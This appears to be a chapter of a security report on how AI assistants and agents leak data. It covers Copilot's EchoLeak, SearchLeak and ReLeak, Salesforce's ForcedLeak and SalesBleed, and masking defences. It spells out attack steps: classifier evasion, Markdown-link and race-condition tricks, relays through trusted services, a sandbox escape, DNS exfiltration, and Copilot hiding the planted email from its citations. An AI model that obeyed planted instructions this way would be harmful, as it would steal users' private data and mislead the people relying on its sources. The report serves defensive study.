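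Row-level permissions limit which rows a user's queries can reach. In one of Redgate's tests, the account had rights to only some sales territories, and its queries returned only customers in those territories. At the bank, this would prevent a stranger from inferring anything about Joan Price, because the conditions in the stranger's queries would never apply to her row. It would not stop an employee who is allowed to read her row but not her balance from inferring the balance.

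These permissions work only if the database can identify the person behind each query. Wang and colleagues warn that many agents connect through one shared account with broad rights, so the database cannot distinguish between employees. Adding row-level permissions achieves very little if the operator keeps the shared account.

Removing the agent's access to the column is simpler and stronger. The database then rejects any query that mentions the column, even in a condition. *Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL* (Miyamoto, Xin and Yamana, 2026) describes a more flexible version for agents. The system labels each column as public, hidden, usable only in conditions, or usable only in totals and averages. As the model writes a query, the system blocks it from generating a column name wherever that column's label forbids it.

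Instructions alone were much less reliable. On one benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 broke the rules in 20% of its queries even though the prompt explained the rules. With the software in place, three open models broke no rules on any of three benchmarks. A bank that rents its model usually cannot control the model's choice of words in this way, but it could check each finished query against the same rules before the database runs it.

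The count of zero rule violations depends on what counts as a violation. If a column can be used only in query conditions, its values can still be worked out by searching, as with SQL Server's masked columns, and those queries count as compliant. A column that can be used only in averages is not safe either, since the average salary of one employee is that employee's salary. Miyamoto and colleagues state that their guarantee does not cover inference from several queries. "Hidden" is the only suitable label for a column whose values nobody should be able to infer.

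Encryption prevents the comparison if neither the database nor the agent has the key, but then the agent can't use the value at all. Some schemes turn equal values into equal ciphertexts so that the database can still match them, which could let an attacker find out which employees earn the same amount.

The survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) recommends protecting statistics with differential privacy, which adds a calibrated amount of random noise to totals and averages. In the tax example, the difference between the two totals would then be mostly noise. A minimum group size would not help there, because both totals cover many people. But if someone asks for Joan Price's own balance, noise large enough to hide it makes the answer useless. Liu and colleagues also object that noise makes database assistants' answers less accurate.

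A daily query limit would do little to stop someone from working out a salary with twenty yes-or-no questions. A limit of ten a day would leave 1,024 possible salaries after the first day and one after the second. Two employees who share their answers could finish in a day, and so could one employee using a single query that returns a range for every row. A useful limit would have to be based on how much the answers reveal about each record, across users and sessions. Wang and colleagues call for a similar control, which would track what an agent has disclosed over a whole session, but they did not build one.

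All of these measures are still needed when the agent is protected from hidden instructions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a database agent whose model never reads the contents of the database, so text planted there cannot influence the model. The paper notes that information can still leak through the agent's analysis and charts.

Microsoft recommends auditing wherever users can write their own queries. An audit log can reveal a search afterwards, since few people have an honest reason to query the same salary twenty times with ever narrower limits. But the attacker can spread the queries over several weeks or mix them with real work, and may already have the value by the time anyone notices. If the agent uses a shared account, the database will log all twenty queries as the agent's, and the bank will need the agent's own records to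 find out who asked.

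## Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025 to 2026: data carried out in links, images and files

An outsider who plants instructions in an email never sees the assistant's replies, so they need another way to get the data out. Researchers found several ways to do this in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant that Microsoft sells with its office software. They disclosed them as EchoLeak (June 2025), SearchLeak (June 2026) and ReLeak (December 2026), and Microsoft has patched them all.

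Copilot already defended against this kind of theft by stripping its replies of links and images that pointed outside the company. This is a form of output masking that hides the address but not the data, so an employee entitled to see Joan Price's card number can still read it.

### How a web address carries data

A web address contains the name of a server, followed by the name of a page or file and sometimes extra values, such as the words somebody typed into a search box. When a browser opens the address, it sends those details to the server, which usually records them in a log. If an address consists of the name of an attacker's server followed by a card number, any request for it delivers the number, even if the page doesn't exist and the server replies with an error.

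An image is more dangerous than a link, because browsers request images automatically as they display a page, while a link sends nothing until somebody clicks it. The employee may see a broken picture or nothing. Browsers and servers generally accept addresses of at least 2,000 characters, so a single image address can carry about 300 words.

Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about the security of language models, had already seen this kind of leak in a dozen products when EchoLeak became public. Willison calls the combination behind it the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. An office assistant is of little use without private data, and much of the email it reads comes from outside, so Microsoft had to block the ways to send data out.

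### EchoLeak: a link format that the redaction missed

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes in detail an attack on Copilot by Aim Labs, the research team at the security company Aim Security. Ravia headed the team, which later became Cato AI Labs. "Zero-click" means that the victim doesn't have to open the attacker's email, follow a link or approve anything. The official record of the flaw is CVE-2025-32711.

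Copilot is a RAG application. When an employee asks a question, it searches the employee's mailbox, stored files, Teams chats and the company's internal SharePoint sites, and puts whatever looks relevant in the model's context. Although only employees can use Copilot, anyone can add to the material it searches by emailing an employee. The attack began with an email of this kind and took effect when the employee asked Copilot a question that caused it to retrieve the message. To make retrieval more likely, the team wrote a long email with sections on many everyday office subjects.

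The hidden instructions told the model to pick out the most sensitive information in its context, so the attacker didn't need to know in advance what the company held. According to Ravia, the attacker could get anything in the context, including the chat history, any document Copilot had fetched, and details such as the names of the user and the organisation.

Microsoft had several layers of protection. One was a classifier that screened incoming text for cross-prompt injection, Microsoft's term for indirect prompt injection. The team got past it by addressing the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning an AI. Such instructions are hard to screen for because ordinary office email often contains requests to look something up and pass it on.

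The redaction of links and images came next. Copilot writes its replies in Markdown, a simple notation that software turns into formatted text. The redaction recognised links and images written in the most common style but missed those in the reference style, which puts the address in a separate place. The software that displayed the reply supported both styles, so the links and images that the redaction missed still worked.

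The redaction would have worked only if it recognised everything the display software treated as a link. An operator can get closer to that by converting the reply to its final format before redacting it. All link notations become the same thing on a web page, so the filter has fewer forms to recognise.

After the redaction failed, an allowlist in the browser still blocked the image because the attacker's server was not on it. The team then looked for a Microsoft service that was on the list and would forward a request to that server. One in SharePoint worked only if the employee accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. The team completed the attack with another, in Teams, that needed no action from the employee.

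The email also told its "recipient" never to mention it, and Copilot left it out of the sources it cited. An employee who checked those sources would have had no reason to suspect the email.

Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent*.

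Ravia thinks the main fault is that a stranger's email can direct the model to a company's private data, which is a more basic problem than the redaction. The team calls it an "LLM scope violation" when an email does this. A defence built on this idea would track where each instruction came from and what data it was allowed to access, and would not have to recognise the data or the link. Aim developed a product to detect such violations, so it had a commercial interest in the diagnosis, but the reasoning matches David C's point about the confused deputy.

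### SearchLeak: an image that loaded before the cleaning finished

A year later, a researcher at the data security company Varonis found a way to take data from Copilot's Enterprise Search, which searches a company's emails, meetings and files. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes three weaknesses that worked only in combination. Microsoft recorded the flaw as CVE-2026-42824.

This time the victim had to click one link to a genuine Microsoft address, which tools that check for suspicious domains were unlikely to flag. The crafted prompt was in the part of the address meant for search terms, and Copilot followed it as though the victim had typed it.

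The attack combines features of direct and indirect prompt injection. An outsider wrote the instructions, as in an indirect injection, but Copilot received them where it expects the user's question, as in a direct one. A classifier that checked only fetched emails and documents would not have examined them, and a rule that let only the user give Copilot instructions would not have stopped them.

Copilot searched with the victim's permissions, so it could reach emails, calendar entries, meeting notes and any indexed company files. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* points out that one-time login codes and password-reset links were the most urgent targets, since they often stay valid for several minutes. Taler's demonstration took an email's subject line, which contained a security code.

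Microsoft had a filter for dangerous formatting. It wrapped the reply in a code block, which makes a browser show an image instruction as text instead of loading the image. However, Copilot added the wrapper only after it had finished writing the reply. The browser displayed the reply as it arrived, so it requested the image before the wrapper was in place.

Suppose a reply takes eight seconds to write and the image address is complete after two. The browser requests the image almost at once, and the filter neutralises it about six seconds later. The finished reply looks safe, so anyone who tested the filter only on finished replies would conclude that it worked. Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on which of two processes finishes first.

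Taler recommends cleaning the output when it is displayed. FINOS discusses the option of clearing streamed replies from the screen afterwards, but that cannot stop a request that has already been sent. Cleaning at display need not slow the conversation much, because the application can show plain words as they arrive and hold back only links, images and anything else that could trigger a request.

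The browser's allowlist should still have blocked an image from the attacker's server. But the list included Microsoft's search engine, Bing, whose search-by-image feature fetches a picture when given its address. The victim's browser sent a request to Bing, which the list allowed, and Bing's servers then requested the image from the attacker's server.

Varonis had used the same kind of link in an earlier attack, Reprompt, which worked against the consumer version of Copilot. Microsoft patched it in January 2026, five months after the report. Taler was surprised that the technique still worked on the business version, which is supposed to have extra protection.

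Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical, but it scored 6.5 (medium) on CVSS, a standard severity scale from 0 to 10. The score was not higher because the victim had to click. EchoLeak had scored 9.3. Microsoft fixed SearchLeak on its own servers, so customers did not have to install anything.

### ReLeak: images again, then saved files and a code sandbox

On 3 December 2026, the team that found EchoLeak disclosed three more zero-click attacks on Copilot (Simonovich 2026, in *ReLeak*). In each, the victim received an email, did not open it, and later asked Copilot an ordinary work question. Copilot fetched the email and followed its instructions, using any private information the victim had permission to see. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* reports that Copilot did not obey direct commands but could be fooled by instructions that looked like legitimate requests. Rahman and Kim had found much the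 same with GPT-4o.

The image attack, CVE-2026-124115, worked much like SearchLeak but required no click. Copilot put confidential information in an image address, the browser loaded the image automatically, and Bing passed the data to an outside server. Microsoft patched the flaw on 15 November.

The next attack, CVE-2026-124132, used files. Copilot can create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF documents and save them in the company's online storage. The crafted email made Copilot save a document containing a link with confidential data in its address. Microsoft's servers process newly saved files in the background, and they requested the link while processing this one.

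*Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Russian for "You don't even have to open the email"; Antipov, 2026) reports that in the team's tests, the data left between one and eight minutes after the conversation had ended. The employee didn't have to open the document. A filter on the chat reply could not have stopped this, because the reply might contain only a note that the file was ready. The protection depended on a saved file doing nothing until a person opened it, and Microsoft's background processing broke that condition. Microsoft patched the flaw on 11 November.

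The last of the three, CVE-2026-78501, used Copilot's code interpreter, which runs programs that the model writes, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. The programs run in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them, and Microsoft guarantees in its documentation that no network traffic enters or leaves it. The team found a way around this restriction and had a program send confidential data directly to an outside server.

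Microsoft patched the sandbox on 17 September. It rated this flaw critical too, with a CVSS score of 8.6, raised from an initial 7.4. Agents that customers build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio can also use the code interpreter, but Antipov says there is no confirmation that the flaw affected them.

A sealed sandbox is usually a stronger control than a filter because it blocks all outbound traffic and doesn't have to recognise sensitive data in any form. But an operator that relies on the sandbox may leave out other checks on the program, and then a single fault exposes everything the program can read. An operator can reduce that risk by limiting which data goes into the sandbox.

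### What an allowlist adds, and how a relay defeats it

The allowlist in Copilot's web page was a Content Security Policy, a set of rules that a website gives the browser. One rule lists the servers from which the page may load images. The browser applies this rule before loading any image, so it doesn't matter how the link is written or when it appears. As in Rahman and Kim's tests, encoding the data doesn't help an attacker either.

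The allowlist partly worked in EchoLeak. It kept the browser from contacting the attacker's server directly, even after the attack had bypassed the classifier and the redaction. Without a relay, the attacker would have had only an ordinary link that the employee had to click.

The list Ravia published has 29 different entries, eleven of which admit every address under a domain. Some breadth is hard to avoid in a product that displays content from so many Microsoft services. One of the eleven is SharePoint's main domain, where every customer gets an address, including an attacker who signs up. Microsoft no longer lets site owners run server code there, which closed the obvious way of collecting stolen data. Even so, a rule that admits the whole domain admits a stranger's site along with the company's own.

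The more serious weakness is a trusted service that forwards requests. The theft then takes four steps:

1. The model writes an image address that begins with the name of a permitted service. Inside it is a second address, which names the attacker's server and contains the data.
2. The browser finds the permitted service on its list and sends the request.
3. The service reads the second address and requests it from its own servers.
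4. The attacker's server records the request, including the data.

The browser checks only the second step and cannot control what the permitted service does next. Security engineers have known about this problem, called server-side request forgery, for well over a decade. The forwarding service is a confused deputy, like the model that follows instructions in a stranger's email.

All three disclosures include an image that travelled through a Microsoft service. EchoLeak used Teams, while SearchLeak and the image attack in ReLeak used Bing. Bing was already on the list in 2025, so whatever Microsoft changed after EchoLeak left a second relay available. The ReLeak team reported its findings between 29 July and 20 August 2026, after SearchLeak. It is unclear whether both attacks used the same Bing feature. If they did, the fix for SearchLeak was incomplete. Otherwise, Bing had more than one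 way of forwarding data.

Taler advises operators to review their allowlists for services that fetch addresses supplied by users. An operator could remove such a service from the list or allow only the pages needed. The service could also have its own allowlist and block requests to servers not on it. Microsoft's customers could do none of this for Copilot, because Microsoft controlled both the list and the services on it.

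A stricter design would stop the model from writing image addresses. The bank's assistant might choose from a numbered set of pictures, and the application would insert the matching address. The model could then show a map of the Castle Street branch but could not add Joan Price's card number to the map's address. This design would prevent Copilot from displaying arbitrary pictures from the web, but many employees could probably do without them.

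A browser's allowlist covers only what the browser loads. The request from the saved file came from Microsoft's background servers, and the program sent its data from the sandbox. The servers and the sandbox each needed their own restriction on outgoing traffic, in line with Amazon's advice to guard every path out of an agent.

A company's own gateway could not have inspected all of this traffic either. When an image goes through Bing, the employee's browser sends the first request, so a gateway that decrypts traffic could find a card number in the address. But the requests from saved files and the sandbox went straight from Microsoft's servers to the attacker's without crossing the company's network, so no equipment there could inspect them.

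### Whether masking the data would have helped

Suppose the bank's staff used Copilot, and one employee's mailbox held Joan Price's card number, a one-time login code, a temporary password, and a confidential email with the subject "Closing the Castle Street branch in March". An outsider would want any of these, but a data mask would treat them very differently.

The card number is the easiest to detect, since a detector can look for its pattern and verify its checksum. A login code is usually just six digits, like many order numbers and dates, so a detector has to rely on nearby words such as "security code". The detector that De Bourcy and colleagues tested was far less reliable without such words. They may be missing from a web address, where text also runs together without spaces. Passwords are even harder to detect, unless the bank keeps a list of them to match against.

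The subject line contains only ordinary words, with no customer name, account number or anything else that a detector of personal data looks for. It is sensitive because the bank has not announced the closure, which a detector cannot infer from the text. A mask could hide it only by covering every email subject, and Copilot would then be little help in managing mail.

The mask would also have had to work in the right place, which differed from one attack to the next:

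| Attack | What a mask on the data would have had to do |
|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Check the inside of image addresses, in every notation |
| SearchLeak | Replace the value before the browser displayed that part of the reply |
| ReLeak, image | Check the inside of image addresses |
| ReLeak, saved file | Check the new document, including the addresses behind its links, before Copilot saved it |
| ReLeak, code sandbox | Check the program and any data it could open, before it ran |

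A mask with the same timing as SearchLeak's filter would have failed for the same reason, however well it recognised security codes. The image request would have sent the code out before the mask replaced it on the screen. A mask that runs in time can still miss values inside links, as Amazon's Comprehend did with email addresses in one of the tests described earlier.

Masking is hardest in the code sandbox. If the model writes Joan Price's card number into a program, a detector can find it there. But a program can also read the number from a file while it runs, so that the number never appears in anything the model wrote. The program could also encode the number before sending it, without the mistakes that models sometimes make when encoding.

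In the image attacks, an attacker could easily have evaded a mask by encoding the data. The EchoLeak attacker had no need to, since nothing checked the data. If Microsoft had added a detector for card numbers, an attacker could have told the model to write the number in another form, as the contestants did at SaTML. A mask would still have stopped careless attackers from taking recognisable values.

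Masking before the model reads the data would work better for login codes and passwords. Few employees need an assistant to read out a login code, so Copilot would be almost as useful if the application removed codes from emails first. The model then couldn't put those codes in an image, a file or a program, though the detector could still miss some. EchoLeak's instructions were to find the most sensitive information available, so with the codes removed, the model would have moved on to the next most sensitive item, which might well have been the branch closure.

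### Sensitivity labels and data-loss-prevention rules

Microsoft also sells companies tools for controlling sensitive documents. A sensitivity label marks a document or email as, for example, confidential. Data-loss-prevention rules restrict what people and software may do with content that has a certain label or contains a recognisable type of data. A bank that bought both might reasonably expect them to apply to Copilot.

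The only available evidence for EchoLeak is Ravia's general statement that, to the team's knowledge, "no admin configuration or user behavior could have prevented the exploitation". That would cover labels and rules, although the statement mentions neither. Nobody seems to have published a test of either tool against SearchLeak or ReLeak, so it is not known whether they would have helped.

Labels probably do little once the model has read a document, because a label belongs to the file. If the model copies a sentence from a confidential file into an image address, the address has no label. A value from a sensitive database column loses its label in the same way when the model repeats it. A rule that searched for card numbers could still find one, provided it ran on image addresses, new files and programs as well as ordinary email.

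Labels could help more if they kept documents away from Copilot altogether, because a crafted email cannot make the model reveal a document that never enters its context. Ravia's statement may be true of the attack as a whole, but an administrator who couldn't prevent the attack might still have reduced what it could reach. The Next Web likewise suggests that letting Copilot index less content would limit what any future flaw could reach. However, this approach would protect only labelled content, and hardly anyone labels an automated email containing a login code.

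### Microsoft's fixes and the researchers' verdict

Microsoft fixed all of these flaws on its own servers, so no customer stayed exposed by forgetting an update. It also meant that, until each fix was in place, customers could protect themselves only by limiting what Copilot could read or switching it off.

Microsoft fixed the sandbox flaw four to seven weeks after it was reported, depending on the exact date of the report. The fixes for saved files and images took about twelve to sixteen weeks, and the earlier fix for EchoLeak took around four months. Microsoft seems to have become somewhat faster, but four flaws are too few to establish a trend.

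*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Cato AI Labs as saying that "too little progress has been made" in the year since EchoLeak. The team says that Copilot still could not reliably tell legitimate instructions from untrusted content, and that Microsoft's injection classifier failed to block any of the three new attacks.

The evidence supports much of this criticism. The classifier failed in 2025 and again in 2026, and an image could still carry data out through a Microsoft service after two rounds of fixes. However, a list of successful attacks doesn't show how many attempts Microsoft's defences stopped. Cato also sells security products for AI, as Aim did, so it benefits when customers doubt the protection that comes with Copilot.

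Copilot's growing abilities were part of the problem. Faisal notes that displaying images, writing files and running code each became a new way for data to leave. Even if Microsoft had fully repaired link redaction after EchoLeak, Copilot could still have been open to the attacks through saved files and the sandbox.

Such gaps have also become easier to find. Cato's researchers used AI agents to write test cases, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt. The agents automated most of the repetitive work of an adaptive attack, and criminals can use the same method.

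No one is known to have used these flaws to steal data. Microsoft confirmed that EchoLeak had affected no customers, according to Ravia, and The Next Web reports that the company found no evidence of malicious use of SearchLeak. For ReLeak, Antipov reports only that Cato knew of no victims or real attacks when it published its findings. Microsoft's statements deserve more weight than Cato's, because Microsoft can search the records of its own servers. A customer would have trouble checking independently, because its own network logs would not include a request that Microsoft's servers made, and Copilot would not list an email like the one in EchoLeak among its sources.

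## Salesforce: masking before the model, and why it was switched off for agents

Microsoft could have limited all of those leaks by keeping sensitive values out of Copilot's context, but an assistant often needs real names and numbers in its finished work. Salesforce, which makes software for keeping customer records, tried to meet both needs with its Einstein Trust Layer, a set of safeguards between those records and outside language models. It masks sensitive values in the prompt and restores them in the reply. Salesforce later switched the masking off for its agents.

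### One prompt through the Trust Layer

Suppose the bank keeps its records in Salesforce, and an employee uses Service Replies to draft an answer to Joan Price. The application combines Price's question with her record in a prompt. Before the prompt leaves Salesforce, the Trust Layer searches it for sensitive data in two ways, according to Salesforce's *LLM Data Masking*. Pattern-based detection looks for values with a recognisable form, such as Social Security numbers, and field-based detection uses the labels a company has given to the fields in its records. If the bank had labelled the balance field as confidential, the Trust Layer would mask Price's balance of $1,204 too.

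The Trust Layer next replaces each value with a placeholder. In the example from Salesforce's *Explore Large Language Model Data Masking*, a training unit for administrators, the name Jim becomes a placeholder labelled Person_0. The outside model writes its reply using the placeholders, and the Trust Layer then puts the original values back, which Salesforce calls demasking. Joan Price's prompt would go through these stages:

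| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| The application's prompt | Tell Joan Price that card 4111 1111 1111 1111 is active and her balance is $1,204. |
| What the outside model receives | Tell [PERSON_0] that card [CARD_0] is active and her balance is [BALANCE_0]. |
| What the model returns | Dear [PERSON_0], your card [CARD_0] is active and your balance is [BALANCE_0]. |
| What the employee gets | Dear Joan Price, your card 4111 1111 1111 1111 is active and your balance is $1,204. |

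If the detector misses a value, the model provider receives it. Salesforce's *Data Masking with Models API*, a guide for developers, says that no detector is 100% accurate and that data from several countries makes detection harder. An audit trail lets the company view the masked data, so the bank would have to protect the trail as carefully as the records.

False alarms cause a different problem, and Salesforce's training unit gives two examples. In one, a user asks for help downloading an Amazon app, but the Trust Layer masks the company's name, so the prompt no longer identifies the app. In the other, the Trust Layer masks a ten-digit sales order number because it looks like a US phone number, and the model's summary of the order may be wrong or useless.

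### Whom the masking protects

This process protects Joan Price's data from the company that runs the model. If that company stored the prompt, or an intruder read it there, it would contain placeholders instead of the data the detectors had found.

This masking does not protect the data from whoever receives the reply. Suppose the bank used the same process for the chat window on its website, and a stranger tricked the assistant into revealing Joan Price's card number. The model would write [CARD_0], the only version it has, and the Trust Layer would replace that with the real number before the reply reached the stranger.

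Whether a crafted prompt succeeds therefore depends on how the application unmasks the reply. It could check whether the recipient has the right to see each value. It could also leave placeholders alone in places from which data can escape, such as image addresses. The results would be:

| How the application unmasks | A stranger asks for the number in the chat | Instructions in a letter put the placeholder in an image address |
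|---|---|---|
| Everywhere, for any recipient | The stranger gets the number | The outsider gets the number |
| Everywhere, but only for recipients with rights to the record | The stranger gets [CARD_0] | The outsider gets the number, because the employee reading the reply has those rights |
| For the same recipients, but only in visible text | The stranger gets [CARD_0] | The outsider gets [CARD_0] at most |

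Salesforce's developer guide mentions no check on the recipient at this step. It also says developers have no programmatic way to handle the masked data, so they apparently cannot leave chosen placeholders in a reply. The gap would matter a great deal in a public chat, but it matters little in Service Replies, because an employee who receives a draft about Joan Price could normally open her record anyway.

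Even with careless unmasking, masking before the model has an advantage over masking its output. Attackers in the SaTML contest got past output filters by having the model encode the secret. If the card number is masked before it reaches the model, the model can encode only the placeholder. The unmasking software would not recognise the encoded placeholder, so an attacker who decoded it would get only the label CARD_0. Questions about single digits of the number would also fail, because the model doesn't have the digits.

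*One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk*, an article by the security company PromptArmor, recommends masking partly for this reason. But the attacker could tell the model to put the placeholder unaltered in a malicious link, and an application that unmasks placeholders everywhere would then fill in the real value.

Tool calls make it harder to time the unmasking. If an agent has to email Joan Price, the email tool needs her real address, so the application must unmask it before the tool runs. The application may also replace any other placeholders in the message with real data just before the message is sent.

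### Why Salesforce switched it off for agents

Salesforce began selling Agentforce, its platform for building agents, in October 2024. In the undated article *LLM Data Masking*, Salesforce says it decided "last year" to disable masking for Agentforce. It also promises to support Anthropic's Claude models soon, which suggests that the article dates from 2025 and the decision from late 2024.

The training unit still listed masking as disabled for agents in July 2026. Salesforce's *Meet the Einstein Trust Layer* describes it as "currently disabled", so Salesforce may turn it back on. Masking still works in Service Replies and other features outside Agentforce.

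An administrator could easily miss this exception. PromptArmor's article on Agentforce explains where to turn masking on, but according to Salesforce, that setting does not cover agents.

Salesforce says that masking adds delay and interferes with how an agent plans and carries out its work, and that many customers reported less accurate answers with masking on. Its example is a user who asks an agent to look up a customer's account and list similar ones. The agent has to read the first account's details and then search for others that share them. If the bank had labelled industry, town and annual revenue as confidential, the agent would receive three placeholders and have nothing to search for.

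The example is convincing for fields like these, but less so for the other data the Trust Layer can mask. PromptArmor lists ten types of data that the pattern-based detector covers, including card numbers, passport numbers and Social Security numbers. Deciding whether two accounts are similar rarely requires a passport number. Salesforce could have kept masking such values and stopped masking the rest, and it doesn't explain why it switched masking off for all of them.

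Delay seems to be the weakest of the reasons. In tests by Agyemang and colleagues, redaction with Presidio added less than 30 milliseconds per prompt, so an agent that called the model ten times would be delayed by less than 0.3 seconds. Salesforce gives no timings for its own detectors, which may be slower.

The loss of accuracy is easier to believe, because an agent's mistakes accumulate. If masking spoiled 3% of steps, a feature that calls the model once would fail 3% of the time because of it. An agent that needs ten correct steps in a row would fail about 26% of the time (1 − 0.97¹⁰).

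Masking also limits how much the model can read. According to its developer guide, Salesforce caps the context at 65,536 tokens (pieces of words) when masking is on, even for models that accept more. Agents are the most likely to reach that limit, since they add the result of each tool call to the context. Salesforce does not give this as a reason for switching masking off for agents.

Salesforce has not published a figure for the loss of accuracy either. The nearest measurement is from RedacBench, where masking by GPT-5 left about 80% of the harmless facts in a text recoverable. This is only a rough guide to the Trust Layer, because the test removed words permanently, while the Trust Layer's placeholders keep the type of each value and the application restores the originals. Operators therefore can't tell whether Salesforce gave up a useful protection for a large or small gain in accuracy.

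### What Salesforce relies on instead

Salesforce names three other protections for Agentforce data. The first is its zero-retention agreements with the major model providers, which forbid them to keep customers' data or train on it. These agreements limit what a provider can do with a prompt later, so they don't defend against a crafted prompt, which takes effect while the model is answering.

Rules on what an agent may do and which data it can reach are more relevant. According to *Agentforce data governance*, a guide by the software vendor Atlan, Salesforce can enforce such rules for whole types of record, single records and single fields, and an agent's access depends partly on whether the user has logged in. Like any access control, these rules protect better against a stranger in the bank's chat window than against instructions hidden in a letter that an authorised employee asks the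 agent to read.

Salesforce also planned to run models inside its own network, starting with Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, so that prompts would never go to an outside provider. This would remove much of the original reason for masking, but it would not protect against crafted prompts, because the model would still read the same records and hostile text.

### ForcedLeak: a stranger's form in the customer database

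In September 2025, the security company Noma disclosed an attack on Agentforce that it called ForcedLeak. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the flaw scored 9.4 out of 10 for severity and that Noma had told Salesforce about it on 28 July. The flaw affected companies that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead, a feature that copies enquiries from a public web form into the customer database.

An outsider could put instructions in the form, and Salesforce would store them as an ordinary enquiry. When an employee asked an agent to deal with the enquiry, the agent followed the instructions, collected other customer data and put it in the address of an image. The employee's browser then sent the data out when it requested the image, as in the attacks on Copilot.

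Neither a zero-retention agreement nor running the model inside Salesforce's network would have stopped this, because the data left through the employee's browser, not through the model provider. Access rules would have limited what the agent could collect, but employees who handle enquiries usually need to see customer records.

Masking might have protected the values that the detectors recognised, but only if the Trust Layer had kept the placeholders in image addresses when it unmasked the rest of the reply.

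Salesforce already had an allowlist of servers from which the page could load images, but one domain on the list had expired, so anyone could have registered it and received the data. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports that Salesforce recovered the domain and began enforcing its Trusted URLs list on the agents' output. According to PromptArmor, software in the Salesforce web app now replaces every link or image address not on the list with a fixed marker before the browser displays the reply. Copilot's redaction was meant to work in much the same way.

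The OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in its AI incident database, describes flaws that the company Capsule Security later found in Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio. These also let outsiders steal data through public forms, and both vendors issued patches.

A third attack got past the link redaction. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, describes SalesBleed, which Zenity Labs disclosed in September 2026. Like ForcedLeak, it began with a Web-to-Lead form, but it carried the data out through DNS, the system that translates server names into numerical addresses. A lookup normally ends at a server chosen by the owner of the name. If the name contains stolen data, the owner receives that data even if the browser never loads a page or image. Salesforce fixed the flaw in the redaction on 18 August.

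Zenity's demonstration extracted company names and deal sizes. The Trust Layer's pattern-based detector covers company names, but a deal size is an amount of money, so only a label on the field would have masked it. Zenity says the same attack could have extracted anything the agent's query tool could reach. A bank could therefore reduce the damage by giving the agent that reads public forms access to very little else.

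Salesforce also offers a detector for prompt injection, which was still in trial when PromptArmor described it. The terms appear to let Salesforce train AI on a customer's data while the detector is on. A company that bought the Trust Layer to keep its data out of training might reasonably leave it off.

### Testing zero retention with bait

With masking off, an agent's prompts contain real customer data, so Salesforce depends more on its providers keeping their promises. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) defines zero data retention as not routinely storing prompts and replies after processing a request. A customer cannot observe this from outside.

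*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that Dragos, an industrial security company, made an unusually large attempt to check such promises. From July to November 2026, its researchers sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained its own bait, such as a web link or a working key to an empty Amazon account. Any use of the bait showed that somebody had read that prompt. *Dragos Canary Study* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that the team traced about 2,000 routes from customer to model.

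Attackers had broken into at least three providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. Constantin (2026) reports in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that in the largest breach, the attackers took every request Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October and tested some of the keys within hours. The provider had rejected some of these requests before any model ran, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *Dragos*, so the attackers must have been copying requests as they arrived. In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests carried a zero-retention flag.

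Not keeping prompts protects them against only some types of breach, as two incidents later confirmed by the providers show. At Together AI, an intruder downloaded samples of prompts that would not have been there if the company had stored nothing. At Phala, an attacker took over a server and could read requests during processing, so deleting each prompt afterwards would not have helped.

Other companies seem to have disregarded the flag without any break-in. Systems at one Chinese AI laboratory, which Dragos did not name, opened links from about two-thirds of the prompts marked for zero retention or no data collection. This need not mean that anyone there was stealing data. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), the Chinese version of the article on OpenRouter, reports an explanation from MiniMax, a Chinese developer, that its security monitoring saved web addresses from some requests and automatically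 visited some of them, including addresses from requests marked for zero retention. MiniMax found no other disclosure to third parties in the requests it checked. Still, a customer who put a private link in a prompt would not have expected a security log to keep it.

In response, OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many model providers, removed three providers. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) adds that the company withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, each a specific model at a specific provider. Some of these removals were only precautions.

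The study probably understates theft, because it detects only thieves who use the bait. Someone looking for bank customers' details might copy Joan Price's record and never try an Amazon key. But many of the leaks involved resellers and other intermediaries, while Salesforce has agreements directly with the major providers. Dragos did not test those agreements, and its results don't show that any of Salesforce's providers broke one.

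Salesforce nevertheless designed its masking for threats like these breaches. An intruder who copied a masked prompt about Joan Price would have found placeholders instead of her name and card number, even if the provider had broken its promise to delete the prompt. Running the model inside Salesforce's own network also keeps the prompt away from an outside provider, without making the agent less accurate. But the prompt then contains the full record, which an intruder in that network could read.

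## Two research designs: redact before the model reads, or after it writes

Salesforce's masking puts the original values back into the reply, where an attacker may receive them. *SD-RAG* (Al Masoud, Arazzi and Nocera, 2026) describes a system that removes sensitive details from retrieved documents before the answering model reads them, and never puts them back. This cannot work for data that a model learned in training, because the application has no document to redact. *CTIGuardian* addresses that case by redacting the model's output.

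### How SD-RAG redacts documents

The operator writes disclosure rules in ordinary language, such as an instruction to hide patients' names. The bank could therefore protect the identity of customers under investigation, a category that no standard detector includes.

Each rule has to reach the passages it applies to. SD-RAG finds them with the same kind of search that a RAG application uses to find documents:

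1. When the operator adds documents, the software splits them into short passages. It attaches each rule to the passages closest to it in meaning.
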